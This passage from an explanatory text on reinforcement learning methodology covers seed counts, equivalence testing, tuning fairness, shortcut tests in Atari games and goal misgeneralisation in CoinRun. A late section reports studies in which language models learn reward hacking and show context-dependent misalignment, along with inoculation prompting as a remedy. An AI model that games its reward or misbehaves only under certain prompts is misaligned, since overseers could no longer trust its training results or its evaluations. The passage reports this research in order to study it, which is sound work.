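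Zhai and Wang also rule out a change in the mix of training tasks too quickly as a rival explanation. Their reason is that the program still draws tasks at random, but dropping groups changes which tasks contribute to the gradient. In a preliminary test on 100 groups, the method wrongly dropped four whose attempts would have ended with different rewards, and all four came from the same type of task.

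The gain is also uncertain. The differences for the four seeds were 4, 6, −2 and 2 points. Their average, 2.5 points, is little more than one of the 50 test tasks. Zhai and Wang say the gain isn't statistically significant, though they still offer a mechanism for it.

Two extra arms would test that mechanism. The first is ordinary GRPO with the learning rate raised by 16%. The second drops the same groups but still counts them in the average, which removes the method's effect on the size of the gradient. If larger steps are the cause, the first arm should show the gain and the second should not. Given how much the results varied between seeds, detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take roughly 15 to 20 seeds per arm. Each of the original runs took less than five hours on two GPUs.

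## Judging how strongly the results support the claim

An experimenter can estimate how many seeds an experiment needs before running it, by comparing the expected difference with the usual variation between runs.

### How many runs a prediction needs

The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual runs. If a method adds 10 points to the average return and runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 0.5. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave medical researchers a rule for the sample size that provides 80% power in a test at the 5% level, meaning one that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference:

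$$n \approx \frac{16 s^2}{d^2} = \frac{16}{(\text{effect size})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs in each group, $s$ the standard deviation and $d$ the true difference between the group averages. The standard error of the difference between two averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. An observed difference must be at least about 2 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 2.84 standard errors. Setting $d = 2.84\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives $n \approx 16s^2/d^2$.

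| Effect size | Difference if the standard deviation is 20 | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 points | 400 |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 64 |
| 1.5 | 30 points | about 8 |

The rule gives slightly too few runs when samples are small. Lehr calculated that the true power is 72% when the rule gives 6 runs and 76% when it gives 10. For an effect size of 1.5, the rule gives 7.1 runs, and rounding up to 8 raises the power to almost 80%.

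The experimenter also needs a good estimate of the standard deviation. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 20, the true figure could plausibly be from 12 to 57, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of that figure. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on a few GPUs, Verma (2026) adds that the standard deviation must be measured between complete runs with different seeds. The variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, doesn't show how much another seed would change the result. With Verma's standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes almost 100.

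These calculations assume that the runs are roughly normally distributed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that tests can have misleading error rates when such assumptions fail. For example, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, ended with very poor results. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the experimenter would overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

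In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), the experimenters trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.0016). This shows how misleading a comparison with five seeds per group can be. One such split doesn't discredit the significance test, because about six of the 126 ways to split ten runs in half should look significant at the 5% level.

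Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If both arms face the same random events, some of the noise cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. Patterson and colleagues point out that using the same seed isn't always enough. An agent with a larger network draws more random numbers when it starts, so the environment may begin in a different state. Giving the agent and the environment separate random-number generators prevents this. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect size of 0.5 takes 32 pairs instead of 64 runs per arm.

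### When a few runs are enough

Testing a mechanistic prediction can take few runs because the experimenter chooses conditions and measurements that make the effect large. In Hussing and colleagues' priming test, five seeds per setting were enough to show whether value estimates would stay below about 100 or grow far beyond it. Ranking algorithms requires detecting whatever gap exists between the best ones, which may be only a fifth of a standard deviation. This is partly why the simulated benchmark comparisons needed hundreds or thousands of seeds.

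Jordan and colleagues caution that scientific testing does not always make the statistics easier. A mechanism may have only a small effect, or the measurement may be as noisy as the return. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and eight times as many if the interaction is half as large. Testing a prediction of no effect can take just as many runs, and claims about mechanisms often include such a prediction.

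### From association to cause

Suppose group A notices that runs with higher visitation entropy tend to have higher returns. This association doesn't show that wide exploration helps, because a lucky set of initial network weights could raise both.

Group A can learn more by setting the size of the bonus itself. In these invented results from the nine-by-nine room, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the undiscounted return is the share of test episodes that succeed:

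| Bonus size β | Visitation entropy (nats) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 52% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 75% |

This is a dose-response pattern. Return rises by 35 to 40 points per nat of entropy at every step, as it should if the bonus works by spreading the agent's visits. But a larger bonus also gives the agent more reward, which could help learning in some other way while entropy rises as a side effect. (With a much larger bonus the pattern might break down, as in the four-rooms experiment, where agents with the largest bonus ignored the goals for a long time.)

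To separate the explanations, group A needs to change the bonus while holding the visits fixed. It can record the training of agents with β = 0 and β = 2, then train new agents entirely on these recordings. Half of the new agents also receive the bonus in their rewards. Since none of them chooses where to go, the bonus can't affect the visits. The results are again invented:

| | Recordings made without a bonus | Recordings made with β = 2 |
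|---|---|---|
| New agent gets no bonus | 30% | 72% |
| New agent gets the bonus | 34% | 75% |

Changing the recordings raises the return by 41 or 42 points. Adding the bonus to the new agent's rewards raises it by only 3 or 4, so nearly all of the original 45-point gain comes through the visits. If the bonus had worked only by supplying extra reward, adding it would have raised the return greatly with either set of recordings, and the top-right figure would have stayed near 30%.

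This kind of test is called mediation analysis because it checks whether the bonus affects the return through the visits. Agents trained on recordings can fail in ways that ordinary agents don't, so group A should check that the new agents match the original ones. Here they do, at 30% and 75%.

The experiment holds everything about the visits fixed, not only their entropy. Recordings made with the bonus probably contain more arrivals at the goal, which could be what matters. Group A could test this by selecting sets of recorded episodes with the same number of arrivals but different entropy.

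Comparing only those runs, with and without the bonus, that happened to have equal entropy would not be a fair substitute for the intervention. A bonus run with unusually low entropy may also have had poor initial weights.

Researchers can't always isolate a cause by experiment. In Verma's experiments, RL changed a language model's word probabilities mostly at "fork" points, where several continuations were plausible. Verma describes this finding as correlational, despite a rank correlation of 0.95. To test whether those changes cause the improvement, researchers would need to train the model on only the words whose probabilities change most, or on only the others.

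### Showing that an effect is absent

Group A's explanation depends on the bonus having almost no effect once the visits are fixed. With ten runs per cell and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 3-point difference between agents trained on the bonus recordings has a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to 22 points. The difference isn't significant, but the true effect could still be almost half the original gain.

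The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. The experimenter therefore has to choose a margin, the range of effects too small to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends fixing this margin before the experiment and reporting it with a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

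Suppose group A sets the margin at 10 points and observes a 3-point difference. With ten runs per cell, the 90% interval is about −12 to 18, so the result is inconclusive. With 70 runs per cell and the same difference, the interval is about −3 to 9, so group A can rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than half a standard deviation takes about 69 runs per cell (roughly 17 divided by the square of the margin in standard deviations). This is slightly more than the number needed to detect an effect of that size. Group A could detect the 42-point effect of the recordings with a handful of runs, but needs about 70 to show that the bonus does little else.

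Some researchers report the smallest margin their data would support instead of setting one beforehand. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this to remove the researchers' choice of margin. It had over 11,000 paired trials, so even a negligible effect would have been statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies changes between versions of language models used as graders, reports similar bounds but does not call them proof of equivalence. For one replication, the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.427, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive. It is better not to treat such bounds as proof of equivalence, because someone still has to decide whether they are small enough. Fixing a margin beforehand prevents researchers from making that decision after they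 know the results.

### Tuning each condition fairly

An experimenter also has to decide whether both arms should use the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Keeping them fixed shows the effect of adding the component to an existing agent and changing nothing else. Tuning each arm separately shows what the agent can achieve with and without the component. A claim that the component is necessary requires separate tuning, because an agent might manage without it at a different learning rate. Patterson and colleagues list untuned agents in ablations as a common error for this reason.

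They recommend, at a minimum, trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. If the experimenter tries six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter, an algorithm with two might get three values of one and two of the other, for six combinations. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) also recommends equal tuning budgets.

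If one algorithm is tuned over more settings than another, it can score higher by chance. Suppose every setting is equally good, runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the experimenter averages five runs per setting. On average, the best of 10 settings will look about 14 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 22 points better. An algorithm tuned over 100 settings would therefore seem to beat an identical one tuned over 10 by 8 or 9 points.

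Patterson and colleagues suggest rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds, which gives an unbiased estimate for those settings. The experimenter may still have picked the wrong settings, and a narrow interval from the new runs won't show that. Patterson and colleagues also propose resampling the tuning runs many times and picking the best setting each time, to see how much the result depends on the selection. But the average of the winning scores is still too high, so the final comparison should use new seeds.

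For a claim about a mechanism, plotting the effect across the whole range of settings is usually more informative. The claim that the bonus increases visitation entropy doesn't depend on tuning if it holds at every reasonable learning rate, but it needs to be qualified if it holds at only one. Showing that an older method always fails is much harder than showing that a new one can succeed, because the older method might work at some untried setting. Patterson and colleagues therefore advise spending more effort on understanding the baseline than on the new algorithm.

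### Counting the tests

If an experimenter tests five measures at the 5% level and there is no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% when the tests are independent. With 20 measures it is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of five tests uses a 1% level. This stricter level raises the constant in Lehr's rule from 16 to 23.5, so an effect size of 0.5 needs 94 runs per group instead of 64. Patterson and colleagues prefer to compare fewer algorithms.

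A correction only works if readers know how many tests the experimenters ran. Experimenters may also try different environments, training lengths or groups of seeds and report the most favourable. When Patterson and colleagues picked the best five of their 30 seeds for each algorithm, their results came closer to the published SAC results than the average over all 30 seeds did. This shows how much selecting seeds can change a graph, though it doesn't show that SAC's developers selected theirs.

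The choice of measure can matter as much. Verma compared four ways of stabilising the training of a language model. One of them, COMBO, had the best accuracy on held-out questions after 40 steps, but it ranked fourth by highest training reward within 100 steps. COMBO had not completed all 100 steps, so it was also at a disadvantage in the second ranking. Verma concludes that researchers should choose the measure and the training budget before they start.

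Preregistration makes such choices public before the experiment. The researchers publish a dated plan with their prediction, main measure, number of runs and tuning procedure. The plan should also say what they will do with runs that crash or diverge, since dropping them can hide a method's worst failures. A good example of a specific prediction, from Patterson and colleagues, is that a new algorithm will need fewer steps to find its first positive reward.

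Exploratory research, which looks for questions worth testing, doesn't need such a plan. Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to decide at the start whether they are exploring or testing a hypothesis.

### When only one long run is affordable

Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one training run should choose a different question instead of running an experiment with too few seeds. Jordan and colleagues suggest a suitable alternative, which is to ask what happens during a single agent's training.

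In their method, the experimenter pauses the agent, changes its exploration method, runs it briefly and measures the result, then restores the agent to its earlier state and tries another method. In a gridworld, the experimenter could measure how much closer the agent gets to the optimal value function. Nobody knows that function in a large environment, so the experimenter might instead count the new areas the agent reaches.

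The saved state must include everything that affects later training, such as the network's weights, the optimiser's running averages, the replay buffer, the visit counts and the state of the environment. The experimenter should also run several branches with the original setting and different random seeds to measure how much they differ by chance.

This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Suppose the main run lasts 200 million steps, and at each of ten points the experimenter pauses it to test three settings with five branches each. If each branch lasts 200,000 steps, the 150 branches add 30 million steps, or 15% of the main run.

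The branches show how a change affects this agent in the short term. They can't show whether agents trained from other seeds would respond the same way, because all 150 branches share one history. Adding more branches would only make the estimate for this agent more precise. The branches also can't show what would have happened if the agent had used the new setting from the beginning. An exploration method that lowers reward at first and raises it after 10 million steps would look bad in every branch. The original setting may also have an advantage, because the agent's networks and stored experience developed under it.

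Verma also considers a single run enough for some measurements, such as how many words from a small, fast model a larger model accepts when the two generate text together. Averaged over many prompts, this number can be precise for a particular pair of models. Verma argues further that low variation within one trial implies low variation between seeds. That doesn't follow in general, because even if one trained model behaves consistently, another seed can produce a different model. Verma does not accept single runs as evidence of small training gains or of a method's stability.

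### Grading the claims

A few recent works state how complete their evidence is. Verma's book does so for a language model trained to use a search engine. Its reward combined the correctness of the answer with several other terms, and Verma removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Some of the entries were:

| Reward used | How far the run got | Verma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Collapsed; stopped around step 600 | Strong |
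| No reward for grounding answers in evidence | Ran out of memory around step 618 | Moderate |
| No penalty for the cost of searching | Paused around step 250 | Weak or pending |
| No penalty for redundant searches | Not started | Pending |

Including the unfinished experiments is more useful than leaving them out, because readers can see which parts of the explanation lack evidence. But the grades mostly reflect whether a run finished and how clear its result was. The "strong" grade reasonably describes one run, since the collapse had already happened when Verma stopped it. A claim about the reward also needs repeated seeds, and the table doesn't give the number of seeds.

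Verma also applied the sample-size rule to earlier claims. The claim that one training run had a large plateau still held. Verma withdrew a claim that training with 4-bit numbers was as good as training with 16-bit numbers, because it rested on one seed. A claim of no difference like this one would also have needed an equivalence margin. A third claim, that one kind of training had made a model worse, had stronger support than Verma had first said.

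These grades still depend on the researcher's judgement. Verma calls a 5-point gain with three seeds "suggestive" in another table but "defensible" in its caption. The status of each run and the number of seeds are therefore more useful to a reader than the grade.

### Questions for a reader

A reader can ask these questions of any paper that claims to explain why a method works:

- What result would have counted against the explanation, and did the researchers say so before running the experiment?
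- Did they measure the supposed cause directly, or only the return?
- Did they set that cause themselves, and does the effect on return disappear when they hold it fixed?
- How large is the effect compared with the variation between seeds, and were there enough runs to detect it?
- If they report no difference, how large a difference could their data have missed?
- Did each condition get the same tuning effort, and did the final runs use new seeds?
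- How many measures, environments and comparisons did they try, including those they left out?
- Which experiments did they leave unfinished, and which claims depend on them?

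## Testing behaviour under changed conditions

A training score doesn't show what an agent would do in states it never visits. A policy's expected discounted return is

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the visitation distribution, with later steps discounted, and $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A state with $d(s) = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, whatever the policy would do there. If two policies start in the same place and act alike in every state they reach, they go on reaching the same states, so they earn the same return.

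Suppose a trained agent always crosses the nine-by-nine room by the same sixteen-move route, which passes through 17 of the 81 squares. The agent has four possible moves in each of the 64 squares it never enters, so about 3 × 10³⁸ policies share this route and earn the same return. Some of these policies would reach the goal from any square, but others would send the agent into a wall if it started elsewhere in the room.

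Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are ones the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are ones only some other policy would reach. Unreachable states are valid positions in the game that no policy can reach from the usual start. A training score covers only on-policy states, which makes it the weakest test of generalisation. Off-policy states are a better test, but the agent may have visited them during training. An experimenter who alters the game to produce an unreachable state can be sure the agent has never seen it.

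Witty and colleagues tested a trained DQN-type agent in their own copy of Amidar, a maze game in which a player earns points by running along line segments while avoiding five enemies. When they filled in one segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten, even though the player was slightly closer to finishing the level. With up to four segments filled in, or with a different starting position, the agent mostly stood still. Its value estimates were roughly right in normal play but always too high in off-policy and unreachable states, so they did not reveal the problem.

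### Two cues in Pong

In Atari's Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up and down to follow the ball. Its height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height while the ball travels towards the agent, and the agent could learn to follow either the ball or the paddle.

Suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the height

$$p = w \times \text{ball} + (1 - w) \times \text{opponent}$$

In ordinary play the two heights are nearly equal, so $p$ is nearly the same for every $w$ and we can't tell from the score which cue the agent uses. But if the opponent stops at height 80 and the ball arrives at height 30, an agent with $w = 1$ goes to 30 and returns the ball. An agent with $w = 0$ goes to 80 and misses, and one with $w = 0.5$ goes to 55 and probably misses too.

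*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites values in Pong's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game and −12.6 in the altered one, where random play scores about −20. Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is attending to everything it should.

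### Games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Earlier studies had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their tasks, where a lower score is difficult to interpret because even a player who understood the game perfectly might do worse. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose variations they expected people to find no harder than the original, and often easier.

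They tested six kinds of deep RL agent on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The total is 30 variations in the text, but 32 in a caption and in the paper's own list. To check that the variations were easier, they recruited people online to play 15 of the games. The final data cover 128 participants, though another passage gives 134. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15.

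These are some of the scores, with the original game first and the variation second:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing: player's colour changes to red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still, in line | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
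| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Participants improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player but gives a larger reward for each robbery, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. Every kind of agent scored much lower across the whole set of variations.

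IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, was the main exception among the agents that see only pixels. Its average score stayed above the level of expert human players even on the variations, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of correcting for old data, its parallel data collection or its smoother updates might be responsible, but they didn't test any of these. It is also unclear whether its network could be the reason, because according to the main text all the other agents use a simpler network, whereas an appendix describes PPO's network as IMPALA-style.

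The other exceptions were object-centric agents, which receive the positions or outlines of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected them. A PPO agent that saw the objects as simple masks scored 96 at Boxing both before and after the colours changed. SCoBots, agents that choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But changes to gameplay still caused large drops in score in most cases for every object-centric agent.

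The comparison with people is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The participants were beginners, so their scores had much less room to fall. In the altered Pong game, PPO's score fell to −15, which is about what the participants scored in the original. The measure of change also makes low scorers' gains look larger, because it divides the change by the player's original lead over random play. The participants' gain of 3 points in Pong counts as an improvement of about 55%, while PPO's loss of 33 points counts as a fall of about 85%. Because all the participants played the variation last, some of their improvement could come from practice. Giving half of them the variation first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the variation.

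None of this accounts for the agents' results. An agent that crosses a busy road 31 times but only 8 times when the traffic stops has learned a behaviour that depends on how the traffic moves.

### Whether a drop shows a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep RL agents consistently rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the right action during training but aren't what the task is about. However, an agent's score could also drop because the altered game offers no reward or because its images are unfamiliar.

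Training new agents on the variation tests the first of these. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in 2024, using three seeds:

| Variation | Old agents, original game | Old agents, variation | New agents, variation | Random play, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
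| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO can learn to play the variation about as well as the original, so the old agents failed because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the new agents scored 0 as well. A kangaroo with no monkeys to punch earns little until it finds fruit or climbs to its joey, and an agent exploring at random may never get that far. A person knows that the joey is the point of the game. The variation is easier for people but offers PPO much less to learn from, so a score of 0 there is poor evidence of a shortcut. (These agents trained on only 10 million frames, and longer training might have helped.)

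Witty and colleagues used the same control in Amidar. Agents trained with extra or filled-in segments, a shifted enemy or a new starting place reached 74% to 94% of the original agent's score. An agent trained with some enemies missing reached only 14%, so a low score in that condition is also weak evidence of what the original agent had learned.

Retraining can't show whether an agent failed because it relied on a shortcut or because the pictures were unfamiliar, since the new agents get used to the new pictures while they learn which cue to follow. Unfamiliar pictures alone can lower an agent's score. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, though PPO's hardly changed. It is hard to think of a shortcut that this change would remove. Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the last layer of their agent's network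 across states, and found that the agent did worst in the altered states where this activity was furthest from any in training.

In Pong, the best test is to measure where the agent moves its paddle when it misses the ball. The experimenter could stop the opponent's paddle at many heights while the ball approaches, record where the agent puts its own paddle, and estimate $w$ from the results. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle should end up near the opponent's height. If the changed picture merely disrupts its play, its errors should depend little on that height.

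A second control would make the picture unfamiliar but leave both cues intact, for instance by drawing the opponent's paddle a few pixels further left while it still tracks the ball. An agent that copes with this change but fails when the opponent stops is probably relying on the opponent. An agent that fails both tests may also be relying on the opponent, or may just be sensitive to any change in the picture.

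The PPO agent with object masks scored 19 in ordinary Pong and still scored 12 when the opponent stopped, although the masks show the opponent's paddle and the shortcut was available to it. The form of the input may affect which cue an agent learns. Training length could also explain the result, because this agent trained for 40 million frames and the ordinary PPO agents for 200 million, and Witty and colleagues found that stopping training earlier slightly improved performance in altered states. Training both kinds of agent for the same number of frames would remove that confounder.

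### Explanations drawn from saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency-map methods and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some claims, such as that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, seem compatible with any result.

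Atrey and colleagues suggest that each claim based on a saliency map state which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise about it, and what behaviour this produces. The experimenter can then change the object and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim implies.

How the experimenter makes a change also matters. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, the rebuilt games described earlier, to change the game's state and have the program draw the result. Even then, a change can affect more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player to a new square also changes its distance from every enemy.

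Experimenters tested three explanations of the behaviour of agents trained with A2C. The best known concerns Breakout, where a player can open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces along behind them. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. When the experimenters shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so its salience depended heavily on its position.

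This weakens the saliency map as evidence for tunnelling, but an agent whose map varied could still aim at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues had tested the behaviour more directly with a PPO agent. They cleared all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would complete the tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit that brick. They repeated this for every brick. The agent hit the bricks in one central column very quickly and a few neighbouring bricks fairly quickly, but took about equally long to hit each of the others. It seemed to send the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

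The second explanation was that the agent playing Amidar might have used the displayed score, which was often as salient as the player, to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. The experimenters froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The resets and random numbers harmed the agent's play most, so the display does influence its actions. But the saliency of the score stayed almost the same under every change, so the maps could not be used to predict which changes would matter.

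The third explanation was that the Amidar agent notices enemies when they come close. The experimenters based it on the saliency maps, where nearby enemies seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames of recorded play, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another, which was enough to cast doubt on this impression. Moving the enemies closer or further away made practically no difference, so the impression was wrong.

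These case studies show that explanations from saliency maps need a separate test, but they cover too few trained agents to show how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

A test on altered states can mislead if the agent has another way to succeed. Tosch and colleagues placed Amidar's enemies close to the player to see whether an agent had learned to avoid them, and it did surprisingly well. Jumping lets the player pass over enemies, and the agent turned out to be using up its jumps at the start of the game. When the experimenters disabled jumping, the agent died quickly unless the enemies followed the fixed paths it had seen in training, which it had apparently memorised.

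Agents also pass some of these tests. In Breakout, Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which their agent had probably never seen. The agent scored from almost all of them, though its results varied a lot. It could not score when the ball was launched horizontally, because the ball then never reaches a brick, and it sometimes got stuck bouncing the ball straight up and down.

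### Capable play towards the wrong goal

The clearest evidence of a shortcut is an agent that still plays well in the changed environment but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that merely failed to interpret the new images would probably play badly. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game where the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels that differed in many ways but always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

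Researchers used a small gridworld to estimate the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than following arbitrary rules. They calculated how likely the agent's path would be in each case. The probability of pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that got lost when it started from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

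The CoinRun agent could have learned either to run to the right or to head for the wall, since the coin lay beside a wall in training. To test this, the experimenters made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it to the right every time. The critic, however, gave the highest values just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different shortcuts, and the value estimates alone would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

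In another experiment, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. This supports the idea that agents had followed the easier cue because nothing in training separated the two cues.

Later work has confirmed the main result and added some detail. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The gap of less than 4 points could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Without the baseline, an experimenter might have concluded that the trained agent was seeking the coin in most levels.

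*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training coins could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level. The amount of variation needed seems to depend on the game. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region in the top right corner and made the region steadily larger. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

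### Changing the training instruction of a language model

Similar questions arise when researchers train language models by RL. A model may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward calculation instead of doing the task. Such training can also lead to emergent misalignment, where a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

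In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the training instruction affects whether this spread occurs. When the instruction presented the exploit as acceptable, the model still exploited the reward in training but misbehaved less elsewhere. The rate of reward hacking in training was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour in other situations, much as a Pong score is a poor guide to which cue an agent follows.

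In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model with an added instruction and then remove the instruction for the test. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a test environment for reward hacking, applied this technique to two Qwen models. The models exploited the reward at rates near 100% with the instruction, but almost stopped when the experimenters removed it. The experimenters conclude that the behaviour depends on the prompt and that the models haven't deeply internalised it.

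A rival explanation is that any fixed instruction would have this effect, because the model learns to misbehave only when that text is present. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this in supervised training, where a model imitates written examples, with four instructions unrelated to reward hacking. They worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it, so the meaning of the instruction matters. But meaning may not explain the whole effect, since *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of it to having a fixed prompt at all.

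Besides removing the instruction, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that resembled the training data in other ways. Inoculation prompting removed misalignment on the standard test questions for all three datasets. Restoring the training instruction brought the misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Less misalignment appeared when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, but some remained.

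The same study reports results for another remedy, mixing the harmful examples with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers to the same questions in the form of code, the rate was 22.3%. Each figure combines three training runs.

A clean result on standard questions therefore doesn't rule out bad behaviour that depends on context. Testers need prompts that share features with the training data, which is difficult if they don't know what the data contained. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised training, so their results are only indirect evidence about RL. In RL, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 finding by Wong and colleagues that inoculation prompting only partly protects against reward hacking. It also notes that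 Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### From policies to algorithms

The Pong, CoinRun and saliency experiments on trained agents all test policies. To test the learning algorithm instead, the experimenter changes the environment before training and lets the algorithm learn from scratch.

If an experimenter moves the goal in the nine-by-nine room to the centre after training, agents from both groups will probably walk to the old corner, because their policies have learned to go there. This result would not show how either method explores. Moving the goal before training would test exploration, because only group A's agents should then find it.

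The retraining results are already tests of this kind. PPO scored 18.1 after training on the altered Pong game, so it can learn to return the ball without help from the opponent's movements. The shortcut therefore comes from the combination of PPO and ordinary Pong, not from PPO alone. Likewise, if CoinRun agents run right because the end of the level is an easier cue than the coin, separating the two cues in a few training levels should help. It did, although the explanation doesn't predict that 2% of levels would be enough.

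*Explore-Go* (2024) explains how exploration could improve generalisation. Along the best route through a task, the background colour might happen to match the right move, so an agent that trains only on that route can learn to choose moves by colour. Training from more of the states it could reach breaks this accidental match, so the agent should do better with colours it has never seen. A demanding test of this explanation would train agents with and without the extra states in two environments, one where colour predicts the right move along the best route and one where it doesn't. If the explanation is correct, the extra states should help more in the first environment.

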